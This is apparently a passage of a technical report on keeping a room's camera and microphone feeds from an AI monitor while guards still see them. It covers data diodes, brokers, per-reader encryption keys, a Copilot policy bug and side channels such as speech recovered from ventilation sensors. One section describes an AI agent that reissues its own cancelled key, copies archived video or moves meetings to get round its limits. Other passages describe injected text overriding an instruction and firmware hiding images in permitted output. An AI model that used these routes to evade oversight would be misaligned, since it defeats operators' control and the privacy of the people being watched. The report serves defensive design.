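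The camera in *StickFigure* (Han and Wu, 2026) has a richer output. It reduces a person to 12 points, such as the head, elbows and knees, and sends only their coordinates and some technical information. The processor discards each frame after extracting the pose. Other software can then use the movements to determine whether someone is walking or has fallen, without receiving an image of the person's face or clothing.

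This narrowing reduces accuracy. On a standard set of videos, StickFigure placed 78.4% of the points correctly, against 85.6% for a much larger model. Software that used its output recognised 75.0% of actions, against 90.3%. In three real rooms, the share of correct points fell to between 66% and 74%. Results were better in a 40-minute session with one elderly person, where it scored 96% (macro-F1) at telling four activities apart. The design currently handles one person at a time, which would not be enough for a control room with several managers.

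Han and Wu state that the user must trust the makers of the camera's processor and firmware. Set-up also requires one ordinary picture of the empty room, which could show a wall chart or a keypad. Han and Wu found that a 36 by 36 pixel version worked about as well, so there is little reason to use a sharper one.

A narrow output also makes later disputes harder to settle. *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a camera for places such as restrooms and locker rooms. The first version sent only written judgments, which left gaps in the evidence when somebody disputed them. The new version sends abstract numerical features, which a cloud service uses to draw moving outlines. Its designers claim that nobody can mathematically reconstruct the original image. Han and Wu are more sceptical of such features in general, because users can't interpret them and attackers have recovered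 images or personal attributes from some.

The trade-off behind this dispute is hard to avoid. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (Lian, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a camera with fixed optics can't both hide a detail and keep it for later. If the measurement contains enough information to reconstruct the detail, anyone who gets the measurement has that information too. The paper's prototype avoids this by changing the camera's physical state and making that state necessary for reconstruction, much like a key. A simpler answer in the control room is for the guards' recorder to keep the evidence and the AI monitor to get a separate sensor with a narrow output.

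### How much information can a narrow output carry?

A connection that carries *R* bits per second for *T* seconds can deliver at most *R* × *T* bits. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds. Video at 4 Mbit/s therefore comes to 115.2 billion bits, or 14.4 GB after division by eight. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Output | Rate | Most it can carry in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | 4 Mbit/s | 14.4 GB |
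| StickFigure's body poses | about 5.0 kbit/s | 18 MB |
| Person Sensor's face reports | about 2.2 kbit/s | 7.9 MB |
| One yes-or-no answer per second | 1 bit/s | 3.6 kB |

At one bit per second, the AI system gets a four-millionth of the data the video would deliver. But over eight hours that adds up to 3.6 kB, enough for about 600 words of plain text at one byte per character and six characters per word, including the space. Compression would fit in more. During a one-hour meeting the sensor could send only 75 words, but if it has memory, it could keep sending information about the meeting for the rest of the day.

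A person detector that works as intended reveals far less than this maximum. If somebody enters or leaves 20 times in eight hours, a list of the times to the nearest second takes about 300 bits. The maximum matters because it also applies to a sensor with faulty or malicious software, as long as something outside the sensor enforces it. Such software could send more data by changing the detector's output pin thousands of times a second. To limit the output to one bit per second, the operator can add a separate circuit that reads the pin once a second and passes on only that reading.

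A connection's normal traffic is therefore a poor guide to its capacity. The open-source detector sends one-byte answers over a link that can carry 100 kB per second. At full speed, that link would deliver 2.88 GB in eight hours, a fifth as much as the video.

Han and Wu suggest an external limit for StickFigure that would admit only records in the correct format and cap the rate, though they have not built it. They argue that raw frames could not pass, because one frame has 41,472 bytes and a pose record has 76. This is right for live video, but a single frame would fit into 546 records, which the camera sends in about 66 seconds. If malicious firmware disguised pieces of a picture as coordinates, a check on format and rate might let through roughly one still image a minute. Sound needs even less data than pictures. Digital radios have long carried intelligible speech at 2.4 kbit/s, so a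 cap of 5 kbit/s would be far too high for any device with a microphone.

### One-way devices

A one-way device, or data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. A typical one has a light source on the sending side and a light detector on the receiving side, with an optical fibre between them. The receiving side has no light source, so it can't send anything back, whatever software it runs.

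Plants use one-way hardware to send readings out while blocking commands from coming in. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners, covers such connections. According to Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, the principles strongly favour pushing data out of the plant, and one-way hardware can enforce this. Waterfall sells such hardware, but the technical point is sound.

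As in the nuclear plants, this arrangement does not hide the plant's data from the AI system, because the device lets data pass from the plant to the system. The AI system may infer from a pump's pressure readings, for example, when the plant runs at full output or shuts down for the night. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that measurements such as pressure and flow can reveal an organisation's patterns of activity.

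To keep secrets in, the operator has to reverse the device so that data can only enter the protected area. An AI system inside could then receive updates from its vendor but send nothing back. The AI would still read the feed, but the vendor would not, and the guards would have to view the AI's alerts inside the area. The operator has to trust the device's maker and installer, and must check that no second cable bypasses the device. Because the sender gets no confirmation of delivery, it also has to number its messages so that the receiver can tell when some are missing.

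### Brokers and separate credentials

With a broker, the AI system never connects to the sensor. The sensor or recorder puts data into a holding area, and the broker checks each item against the operator's rules on content, time and recipient. The broker releases or withholds the item and records the decision. During the managers' meeting, for instance, it could release a smoke reading every few seconds and withhold all video.

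The audit helps less when data moves quickly. An employee can review an hourly average before it leaves the holding area but can't review 25 video frames a second, so the audit of a live feed happens after the AI system has the data. A broker also can't prevent disclosure through items that its rules allow, and it is a valuable target because it holds copies of everything it withholds. The operator has to trust the broker's software, clock and administrators.

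A simpler arrangement gives each reader its own credentials, such as a password or digital key, which the stream server checks before it sends any data. At two o'clock the operator can cancel the AI monitor's key and leave the guards' key in force, which isn't possible if they share one. But this stops only requests made with the monitor's own key. The monitor may have another reader's password or get a copy of the video from the recorder. An AI agent that can read files on the guards' computer might find their key there. The operator therefore has to trust the stream server and everyone who holds a valid key.

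### Permissions and instructions for AI agents

In an AI agent, the model usually produces a request, such as "open camera 3", and ordinary software carries it out. That software can check each request against a list of allowed requests and refuse any others.

A permission list works only if its author has thought of every action that exposes the data. An agent without permission to open the camera may still have permission to take screenshots, and a screenshot of the guards' screen would show the camera's picture. Meta's Muse got the text of Signal messages in a similar way, through notifications. In many products the agent's vendor also writes the program that checks permissions, so the operator has to trust the company whose system it wants to restrict.

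In May 2026 the American, Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security agencies released joint guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026) named among the risks privilege escalation, in which a program gains rights nobody intended to give it. According to TechInformed, the agencies warned against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems and advised starting with low-risk tasks. For a secure site, this suggests starting an agent with no sensor access and adding one feed at a time.

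Telling the AI not to look is weaker still. The operator adds an instruction such as "ignore the camera between two and three" to the model's input, but the feed keeps arriving. By the time the model can follow the instruction, the pictures are already in its input and may be in the vendor's storage. The instruction may make the model less likely to mention the meeting, but another instruction hidden in a document or on a sign could override it. The operator has to trust the model, the vendor and everyone who can put text in front of the model.

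### The methods compared

The methods below are ordered roughly by how much they hide, but a method's rank can change with its set-up. For example, a one-way device that faces outward hides less than a well-run broker.

| Method | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Whom the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor in the room | All capture by that sensor | Hidden sensors and devices people carry in | The people who search the room |
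| Power or signal wire broken | Capture, or delivery over that wire | Batteries, memory cards, second microphones | The installer and anyone who can reach the switch |
| Lens shutter | The picture, for every reader | Sound, and video if somebody forgets to close it | Everyone who enters the room |
| Sensor that releases only derived data | Raw data, if the isolation is genuine | The answer itself, and anything hidden in it | The maker of the sensor and its firmware |
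| One-way device | All traffic in the closed direction | All data in the open direction | The maker and the installer |
| Broker with an audited holding area | Items that break the rules | Permitted items, and mistakes in the rules | The broker's software and administrators |
| Separate credentials | Requests under the AI's own name | Borrowed keys and copies from other readers | The stream server and all other key holders |
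| Agent permissions | Listed or recognised actions | Other actions that expose the same data | The agent's vendor |
| Instruction not to look | Nothing | The whole feed | The model, its vendor and anyone who can address it |

Operators can combine these methods. For example, a person detector behind a one-way device can't receive a command to switch on face recognition, and a circuit that reads the detector's output only once a second limits how much it can send.

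### Why the AI must not administer its own limits

Many organisations would like an AI agent to manage their networks and recorders. If an agent that must not receive a feed also manages the broker, it can remove the limit. This violates the first requirement of Anderson's reference monitor, that nobody can tamper with the mechanism that enforces access.

The agent can cause a breach without bad intentions. Suppose the operator asks it to fix any camera that stops delivering video. When the control room's feed disappears at two o'clock, the agent finds that its key was cancelled and issues a new one. An agent with access to the recorder could also copy the missing hour from the archive, or delete old log entries to free space on a full disk.

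An agent can also control the limit indirectly. If the feed closes according to the room calendar, an agent that can move meetings controls the limit. So does an agent that can reset administrators' passwords, restore old settings from a backup or write the rules that an employee approves without reading.

The operator should therefore have named people administer the recorder, broker and permissions, through accounts that the AI system can't use or reset. The AI system's computer should have no network connection to the pages where administrators change settings. The AI system may still report that a feed is missing or ask for it back, as long as a person who knows about the meeting decides whether to restore it. This is less convenient, because somebody has to be available when a real fault occurs at night.

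### The cost of blindness

Closing the feed also stops the AI monitor's safety alarms. The expected number of accidents it misses is

*m* = *a* × *p* × *T*

where *a* is the number of accidents per hour, *p* is the share that the monitor would have caught and *T* is the number of hours without the feed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the room has one accident in 2,000 hours and the monitor catches nine out of ten. Closing the feed for an hour then carries a risk of about 1 in 2,200 of missing an accident. If the meeting takes place on a Friday at two and nobody restores the feed until eight on Monday morning, the risk rises to about 1 in 34. The meeting itself may be a small danger compared with forgetting to switch the monitor back on.

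The operator therefore needs the smoke detector or the watching guard in place as a substitute before closing the feed. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators' safety and incident procedures to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's results against other sources, such as temperature and vibration sensors or their own senses. The same sources can replace the AI during the meeting.

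The display must make it obvious when the monitor is off or has lost its feed, so that the guard who takes over knows. A monitor that receives black frames from a covered camera may keep reporting that it has found no smoke, which is worse than reporting nothing. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may miss safety information and lose the skills to work without it, so guards also need to practice the job they take over.

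A timer that restores the feed automatically could do so while the managers are still talking, but without a reminder, people might forget to restore it. A reasonable compromise is a timer that sounds an alarm at the guards' desk. A guard then looks into the room and restores the feed by hand. In a fire, the guard should be able to restore it at once. The emergency signal has to come from a person or an independent detector, because an AI monitor that could raise it could reopen its own feed.

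The managers should wipe the whiteboard before the video resumes, or the first frame will show the AI monitor what they wrote. The guard should then confirm that the monitor is working and that it has received only live video, with nothing from the missing hour.

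## How can a feed be closed to the AI while others still read it?

The guards' recorder and the AI monitor can both receive the control room's video because a device or program along the way copies it for each of them. To close the feed to the AI monitor alone, the operator has to find what makes the AI's copy. That may be the camera, a network switch, a recorder or a computer's operating system.

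### How one sensor gets several readers

Many network cameras run a small server. Each program that uses the video opens its own session, and the camera sends it a separate stream. The operator can end the AI monitor's session and refuse a new one without interrupting the guards' session.

With multicast, the camera sends a single stream to a group address, and the network's switches copy it to every machine that has joined the group. The camera has no list of those machines, so the operator can't remove a reader at the camera. The operator has to block the AI monitor's machine at the switch, or encrypt the stream so that only the guards can decode it.

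Robots often use publish-and-subscribe software, such as the Robot Operating System (ROS). The camera program publishes its frames under a topic name, and other programs subscribe to that name. A patrol robot's obstacle detector and an AI agent that describes scenes could both read the same frames. Unless somebody has turned on access controls, a developer can add another subscriber without changing the camera program.

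A recorder typically takes one stream from a camera and sends it on to screens, phones and analysis software. Someone who checked the camera's sessions would find only the recorder, not the other readers.

Phones and computers share their built-in sensors in a similar way. In Android, only a system program called the Media Server can open the microphone directly, and every app has to request sound from it (Petracca, Sun and colleagues, *AuDroid*, 2016). Android checks the app's permission at each request, so one app can lose access while the others keep theirs.

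In all these arrangements, "off" means that one reader is disconnected, but the sensor may still be running. If an operator reports that the camera was off for the AI monitor, the managers still need to know who else had a copy of the feed.

### A laptop camera that changes hands

Some laptops contain a small vision chip that uses the camera when the main system does not. *media* (Wu, 2023), a proposed set of changes to the Linux operating system, describes one such chip, Intel's Visual Sensing Controller. The chip receives images directly from the laptop's main camera and runs its own AI on them. It can detect a face to unlock the screen, or detect that somebody is present to wake the laptop or adjust its backlight. It sends these events to another Intel component, which combines them with data from other sensors.

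The camera can serve only one of the chip and the main processor at a time, and by default it serves the chip. When somebody starts a video call, the Linux driver first notifies the chip's AI module that the main processor is taking the camera, then has the chip route the image data to the main processor. The camera's power line also runs to the chip and not to the main processor, according to a comment by Intel (2023) in the driver's source code.

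Closing the last video app therefore may not switch the camera off, because the chip may resume control of it. A security officer who lists the programs using the laptop's camera could find none while the chip is still analysing images of the room.

The chip also has a privacy mode, in which neither its AI nor the main processor can get an image. A visitor to a secure room would want this, but the chip itself provides the mode, so the officer would have to trust Intel's design or cover the lens.

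Intel still uses this arrangement. In May 2026, Vadillo (2026) contributed a Linux driver for Intel's newer Computer Vision Sensing devices, which come with three recent families of processors. Control of the camera again alternates between the main system and the device's firmware, and the main system releases the camera only after a delay. The driver helps control the camera's privacy light, but Vadillo doesn't say whether the light comes on while the firmware has the camera.

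Neither driver's description suggests that the chip stores images or sends them out of the laptop. But the AI reads the camera feed below the operating system, where a secure site's usual administrator settings may not cover it. For a laptop that enters a SCIF, a physical shutter would be better evidence that the feed is closed to the AI than a camera permission would be.

### What a mute button closes

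A mute button stops the other people in a call from hearing a participant's microphone. In *Are You Really Muted?*, Yang, West and colleagues (2022) investigated whether it also stops the conferencing app from accessing the microphone. They first surveyed 223 people who had worked from home during the pandemic. Of these, 173 thought an app should have access to the microphone only during a meeting and while they were unmuted. When asked about their usual app, about half thought it had access during mute and half thought it did not.

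The team then traced microphone data through ten apps on Windows, macOS and Linux, with mute on and with mute off. The apps behaved in three ways:

- Apps that ran in a web browser used the browser's own mute, which cut off the sound before it reached them. The browser's microphone indicator went out.
- Most apps installed on Windows or macOS kept their access but read only status information, such as whether the microphone was silent. This lets an app warn people who talk while muted. The operating system's indicator stayed on.
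- Webex, Cisco's conferencing app, continued to read the sound just as it did when unmuted.

Yang and colleagues could not determine what Microsoft's Teams and Skype did, because those apps bypass the part of Windows that the team was monitoring.

The team examined the Windows version of Webex more closely and found that it sent statistics to a Cisco server once a minute while the user was muted. These included the maximum, mean and minimum gain, the amount by which Webex adjusts the microphone's level. The values followed the loudness of the room, so the team tested whether they also revealed what was happening there.

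The researchers played videos of six activities (music, cooking or eating, talking, barking dogs, typing and cleaning) into muted Webex meetings for more than 180 hours. A classifier that received only the gain values identified the activity with 81.9% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The conditions were fairly easy, with one room and one activity at a time. Sounds had to last at least a minute, and the classifier often confused cooking with typing. Still, the experiment shows that a company can truthfully deny receiving any sound while receiving information about it.

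Cisco changed the app after the team contacted it. Kulkarni wrote in Cisco's *Innovation Behind Webex Mute* that the January 2022 release set the gain values to zero during mute, although Yang and colleagues described Cisco as still working on the problem in February. According to iTnews' *Videoconferencing apps can access muted mics*, West, a lead author of the study, later confirmed to a reporter that Cisco had stopped sending the audio statistics.

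After the change, the Webex app still read the microphone while a user was muted. Kulkarni explained that the app has to sample the microphone to warn people who talk while muted, and that it does this on the user's own computer. He also wrote that Webex had never sent audio to Cisco's cloud during mute. Pressing mute closed the microphone to the other participants and, by these accounts, to Cisco's servers.

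Yang and colleagues recommend that operating systems provide a mute like the browser's. That mute acts in the program that supplies the sound, so a muted app gets no audio and the indicator matches what the app receives. In the control room, the equivalent program is the stream server.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

In January and February 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, processed emails that a policy had put off limits to it. The case involved email, not sensors, but the operators wanted the same kind of limit, one that let employees read the messages but kept the AI from doing so.

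An organisation can set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that excludes from Copilot all files and emails with a given sensitivity label, such as "Confidential". According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a code error let Copilot Chat use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

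TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that a sent email presumably contains the thread it answers. If so, Copilot could have read an incoming message through the reply in Sent Items, even though the policy worked correctly on the Inbox.

Customers first reported the fault on January 21. Microsoft logged it on February 3 and, according to The Stack, found the error and began to deploy a fix within three hours. The fix was still reaching some customers on February 19. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the error began on January 21 or earlier. An organisation that checked its policy settings during those weeks would have found nothing wrong with them.

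Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This may well be true, since the emails were users' own drafts and sent messages. But the policy was meant to restrict Copilot, which processed the text anyway. Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that Copilot is designed to exclude protected content. It did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries within them.

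Suppose a guard asks the AI monitor for a summary of the managers' meeting and gets one. The guard was allowed to watch the meeting, so no person has learned anything forbidden. But the managers' limit has failed, because it was meant to keep the meeting from the monitor and the vendor's data centre behind it.

Even a working policy lets some information through. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repaired version with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot withheld the contents but confirmed that it had found an internal reference to the project, and sometimes a project's existence is itself sensitive.

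### The same label in different applications

The Copilot error was an accident, but labels also have different effects in different applications by design. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* describes the variation as slight. Some of the exceptions that Microsoft lists in its guidance for administrators are important, though:

- Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.
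- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels or encryption on data that it gets from outside sources through plugins and connectors.
- A DLP policy cannot stop Channel Agent, an AI that answers questions in a Teams channel, from summarising labelled files.

Channel Agent also checks only the permissions of the person who asks, so other members of the channel may read a summary of a file they are not allowed to open. Microsoft warns the person who asks about this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off. If they leave it on, Microsoft could not give the same assurance about Channel Agent that it gave about the email fault.

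Since mid-2024, administrators have been able to set a label so that Office programs do not send a file's contents to Copilot. But Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* quotes earlier Microsoft documentation stating that Copilot could still use such a file in Teams and in its browser chat.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that it was extending the setting to more platforms and to all connected services that analyse content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026). Copilot can still find the files because the search index includes them, but it cannot extract their contents. The setting does not appear on the normal administration pages, so administrators must use typed commands to see which labels have it.

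The block also disables features that nobody meant to exclude, including suggested replies in Outlook and, in the older version of Outlook, a check for emails that might break data loss prevention (DLP) rules. Closing a feed to the AI can turn off a safeguard that depends on the same connection, so the operator should first list everything that uses that connection.

### Five paths from one camera

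In the control room, video or information derived from it can reach the AI monitor by at least five paths. Each arrow below is a connection that can carry information.

| Path | What the AI monitor could receive |
|---|---|
| Camera → stream server → AI monitor | Live video |
| Camera → stream server → recorder → AI monitor | Archived video of the meeting |
| Camera → stream server → alert log → AI monitor | Text such as "six people in control room" |
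| Camera → stream server → shared dashboard → AI monitor | A still picture or a head count |
| Camera → stream server → second AI agent → AI monitor | An answer to "Is the control room free?" |

These arrows form what mathematicians call a directed graph. Let *R* be the set of all devices and programs that can be reached from the camera by following arrows. The operator has denied the camera's information to the AI monitor only if

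AI monitor ∉ *R*

which means that no path from the camera to the monitor remains. Closing the live stream removes one arrow and leaves four complete paths.

An operator could close all five paths by removing the arrow from the camera to the stream server, but this would also cut off the guards' view, as covering the lens would. If the guards must keep the picture, that arrow has to stay. No two of the five routes from the stream server to the AI monitor share an arrow, so the operator then has to remove at least five arrows.

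The best place to block the second agent's answers is where they enter the AI monitor, because the block then works wherever the agent gets its information. If the operator instead stops the stream server from sending video to the agent, the agent may still have access to the recorder and be able to answer questions about the meeting.

This also makes the limit easier to check. The example contains eight devices and programs, counting the guards' screen. Any of them might send information to any other, so there are 8 × 7 = 56 possible arrows. Only seven lead into the AI monitor. An inspector who can fully examine the monitor's inputs doesn't have to understand the rest of the network.

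The operator can rarely close every input, because the AI also monitors other rooms. It may need the alert log to detect a fire in the basement, for example. The operator then has to filter the log, which works only if each entry records which sensors it came from. An entry that a guard typed after watching the screen will probably lack this information.

Small failure rates also add up. If each of the five closures works 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, all five work at once only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). These figures are illustrative, but this compounding is why an operator should prefer a few well-tested barriers to a long list of settings.

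The AI could still learn about the meeting later from stored copies. The path from the recorder to the AI monitor must stay closed for that hour of video until the operator deletes the video, even if this takes months. The same applies to the second agent if it keeps notes or remembers past conversations.

Information can reach the AI by paths that do not appear on any network plan. Petracca and colleagues found that one phone app can pass information to another through the air, by playing sound on the loudspeaker while the other listens through the microphone. Android checked each app's permission for the microphone, but its checks did not cover the channel between the two apps. Similarly, if a loudspeaker reads control-room alerts aloud in the corridor, a corridor microphone that the AI monitor still uses could pick them up.

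Petracca and colleagues built AuDroid, an Android extension that accounts for such channels. Before a program gets the microphone or loudspeaker, AuDroid works out which channels the new access would create and checks whether information could flow from a protected program to an untrusted one. If so, it blocks the access, or lets a trusted program or the phone's owner resolve the conflict. In tests with 17 widely used apps, AuDroid stopped all six types of attack that the team had identified, and the apps still worked. It delayed each use of the microphone by less than 25 microseconds.

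AuDroid comes closer than a list of permissions to what an operator needs, because it evaluates whole paths. But it covers only sound on a single phone whose operating system is trustworthy. A facility's paths run through products from many vendors, and no single program controls all of them.

### Giving each reader its own sensor

If the AI monitor has its own sensor, the operator can disconnect it without affecting the guards' feed. The sensor itself is then off, and an inspector can check this by looking at the plug. The AI's sensor can be one of the person detectors described earlier.

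This remedy closes only the live path. The guards' camera still supplies the recorder, the alert log, the dashboard and the second agent, any of which may pass information to the AI monitor. The site also has to buy and maintain more sensors, and each additional sensor in a sensitive room is another device that somebody could misuse. The remedy is a good choice where the guards' system has no connection to the AI monitor.

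### Giving each reader its own key

Encryption can protect the video wherever a copy goes. The system encrypts the stream with a content key, then encrypts that key separately for each reader, using a key that only that reader has. The guards' recorder and the AI monitor can receive identical streams, and each decrypts the video with its own copy of the content key.

At two o'clock the system creates a new content key and sends it to every reader except the AI monitor. With ten readers, this takes nine short messages. The monitor may still receive the encrypted stream, for instance by multicast, but can no longer decrypt it. The separate credentials described earlier only control who can request the video from the stream server, whereas withholding the key also protects copies that the monitor gets from somewhere else.

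The content key has to change before the managers begin to talk, because the AI monitor can still decode anything encrypted with the old key. Withdrawing a key also doesn't erase video that the monitor has already decoded. The archive path stays closed only if the recorder stores the video in encrypted form, rather than decoding the stream first and saving ordinary video.

Microsoft's Double Key Encryption, an example from office software, protects a file with two keys, one of which the customer controls. Microsoft states that Copilot cannot access these files, even while a user has one open in an Office program. A label works only if each application applies it correctly, and the 2026 fault showed that an application can fail to do so. A program without the key cannot read the file even if it has the same kind of error.

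However, somebody has to decrypt the material to use it, and another program may read it at that point. Microsoft warns that Copilot in its Edge browser can refer to some encrypted content in the open tab, even when the user has no right to copy it, unless data loss prevention (DLP) rules apply in Edge. In the control room, the alert software, the dashboard and the second agent all need decrypted video, so the AI could still get information from the feed through any of them.

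### Authenticated branching in nuclear safeguards

International inspectors who check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use face a related problem. They want readings from a plant's own instruments, but the operator doesn't want the inspectors' equipment to interfere with the plant's work. Thomas (2016), in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*, notes that inspectors and operators typically use separate instruments, though cost and space limit this.

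The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) gives the inspectors a protected copy. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, describe a box measuring 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres that the plant inserts in the instrument's cable, close to the sensor. It works as follows:

1. The operator's signal runs straight through the box on a continuous wire, so it still arrives if the box loses power.
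2. A circuit senses the signal and copies every bit, in both directions, without interpreting it.
3. An isolation barrier prevents the inspectors' side from putting any signal onto the operator's wire.
4. A small computer groups the copied data into packets, adds the time, signs each packet and encrypts it.
5. The packets go to the inspectors' computer on a separate cable, along with regular "heartbeat" messages that show the box is working.

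EDAS was designed to guarantee that a second reader receives all the data, but the same layout could give the managers in the control room the hour-long cutoff they want. The guards would use the main line and the AI monitor would use the branch. Somebody could unplug the branch at two o'clock without interrupting the guards' video, and an inspector could confirm that the cable was out. The prototype handles serial data from instruments such as barcode readers, so a camera would need different hardware.

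The digital signature shows which box produced a packet and that nobody changed the packet afterwards, but it doesn't stop the receiving computer from passing the contents to other programs. Thomas and colleagues point out that this computer needs its own protection once it has decrypted the data.

The prototype also could not detect when someone had disconnected the operator's cable. If the signed record contains heartbeats but no readings, the instrument may have sent nothing, or it may have been unplugged from the box. Similarly, a signed record of the control room's camera could prove what the box received, but not that the box was connected to the right camera throughout the meeting.

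A field trial followed the prototype. *Field trial of the enhanced data authentication system (EDAS)*, a 2017 article in the *ESARDA Bulletin*, presents the branch as a complement to inspectors' own instruments, useful for explaining anomalies. An operator who adapted the idea would also want a source of evidence besides the branch.

### Closing the paths that remain

None of the three remedies closes all five paths:

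| Remedy | Live stream | Archive | Alert log, dashboard and second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor for the AI monitor | Closed while its sensor is disconnected | Open | Open |
| A key for each reader | Closed after the key change | Closed if the stored video stays encrypted | Open |
| A separate branch for the AI monitor | Closed while the branch is unplugged | Open | Open |

The paths in the last column need a rule about the feed's other readers, and AuDroid's division of programs into protected and untrusted would suit this purpose. During the managers' meeting, every program that receives the camera's video would count as protected, and the AI monitor would count as untrusted. The recorder, the alert software, the dashboard and the second agent could keep working for the guards but could not send anything to the AI monitor.

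The operator would need exceptions, because the monitor should still receive fire alerts. A guard could release an alert by hand, or a simple filter could pass on only a fixed fire signal. Each exception reopens a path, so it should carry as little information as possible.

The second agent is the hardest program to reconnect to the AI monitor after the meeting. A recorder's files have times and camera numbers, so the operator can withhold the right hour. But an agent that has processed the meeting may mix what it learned into its notes and later answers, where no filter can reliably detect it. It is safest to keep the agent off the camera feed during the meeting too. If the guards need the agent during that time, they should restart it without its notes or memory from that hour before the AI monitor can question it again.

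## What can the AI still learn from the feeds it keeps?

Suppose the operator has closed every path from the control room's camera and microphone to the AI monitor. The monitor still receives other feeds, either because it needs them for its safety work or because nobody thought they were sensitive. These might include a door counter, a power meter and the ventilation system's pressure readings.

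An AI without a microphone feed may still be able to learn what people say, because speech makes air vibrate, and the vibration moves cups, walls and pressure sensors as well as microphones. It may also be able to tell who is in a room without a camera feed, because people badge in at the door, switch on equipment and have recognisable voices.

### Side channels and ordinary inference

A side channel is a feed that reveals something it was not meant to reveal. A ventilation sensor that picks up speech is one example. Webex also used to send volume statistics while users were muted, and researchers could often tell from them what was happening in the room.

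Ordinary inference uses data for their intended purpose. A badge log, for example, is meant to record who went through a door. If six managers badge in at two o'clock, an AI system can conclude that they are meeting.

This difference affects the operator's choice of defence. A ventilation controller doesn't need speech, so the operator can remove it from the pressure readings and keep the useful part. But a badge log loses most of its use without names. When the AI can learn something by ordinary inference, the operator often has to withhold the data altogether or accept that the AI will learn it.

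### Sound from silent video

*The Visual Microphone* (Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2014) showed that sound can be recovered from silent video. Sound makes lightweight objects move, by roughly a hundredth to a thousandth of a pixel in the team's videos. The team recovered six spoken sentences from high-speed video of a bag of potato chips. The recovered speech scored between 0.59 and 0.77 on a standard intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for a laser instrument built to measure vibration.

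The controlled tests were run under favourable conditions. The camera took 2,000 to 20,000 frames per second and stood half a metre to two metres from the object, under photographic lamps. The sound ranged from 80 decibels (about the level of an actor's stage voice) to 110 decibels. Even then, the method recovered almost no sound from a brick. A more realistic test used sunlight and a person talking near the bag, with the camera behind soundproof glass at a distance of 15 feet (4.6 metres), according to MIT News. The recovered speech was noisy but comprehensible.

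Davis and colleagues also used an ordinary camera, at 60 frames per second, to film a candy bag near a loudspeaker playing a recorded poem, and partly recovered the poem from the video. They give no maximum distance because the result depends on the object, the loudness, the light and the magnification.

Low magnification probably protects the control room. In one test the camera recorded 17.8 pixels for each millimetre of the object, so a picture 1,920 pixels wide would cover only 11 centimetres. A camera that covers five metres of the room would record the same movement about 46 times smaller, and compression would probably remove much of what was left.

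Sound can reveal information even when its quality is too poor to make out the words. Davis and colleagues identified speakers' gender from unintelligible speech, and some listeners recognised a song without understanding the lyrics.

Later researchers reduced the need for high-speed cameras, according to *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum* (2026), which recovers sound from reflected laser patterns. In *EvMic* (2025), Yin, Guo and colleagues combined a grid of laser light with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole frames. An ordinary room camera has no laser, so these advances matter more to people who search rooms for spying equipment than to an operator limiting an existing feed.

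### Sound from a phone camera's motion data

Phones steady video by measuring their own movement with a gyroscope. Some phones pass these readings to apps as metadata, alongside the pictures. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that the readings also contain vibrations from the phone's loudspeaker. This is research on motion sensors, but here too the sound comes from a camera feed.

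Android normally limits apps to 200 motion readings per second so that apps cannot use motion sensors as microphones. In a test of 50 phones, 37 supplied gyroscope readings through the camera, and 26 of those did so faster than the limit allows. On phones that supplied the fastest readings, turning off the system's microphone and camera switches did not stop the readings.

Six phones from 2025 and 2026 supplied 800 to 1,000 readings per second. With these phones lying on a table at full volume, the team's software got 52.1% of the words right on average. Accuracy fell to 45.7% when the phone was held in the hand. On the table, it fell to 34.7% at 80% volume and 19.2% at 60%.

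The method works only for sound from the phone's own loudspeaker, because people talking in the room and sound in earphones barely move the phone's case. The managers' conversation would therefore be safe from it. But if a colleague joined by speakerphone, an app with permission to use that phone's camera might recover about half of the colleague's words.

### Speech from ventilation sensors

Differential pressure sensors compare the air pressure at two points. Ventilation systems use them to control fans and to keep spaces such as cleanrooms at the right pressure. *A Fly on the Wall* (2024) reports that these sensors can partly reveal speech, and describes a test in which 18 volunteers transcribed 20 reconstructed recordings.

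Tamiti, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *WaLi*, went further and reconstructed speech with an unrestricted vocabulary. When the sensor took 2,000 readings per second, speech recognition software got about 20% of the words wrong. At 500 readings per second, it got about 38% wrong. At 250, the speech was unintelligible, though a listener might still detect a few expected words.

The speaker had to be within 1.2 metres of the sensor's opening, face it, and talk at 60 decibels or more. Other people's voices made the results worse. The companion paper, *HVAC-EAR* (Tamiti, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), describes a demonstration in a working cleanroom with a volunteer half a metre from the opening. The site did not let the researchers collect a large set of recordings, so they trained their software on 900 minutes of speech from a test bench.

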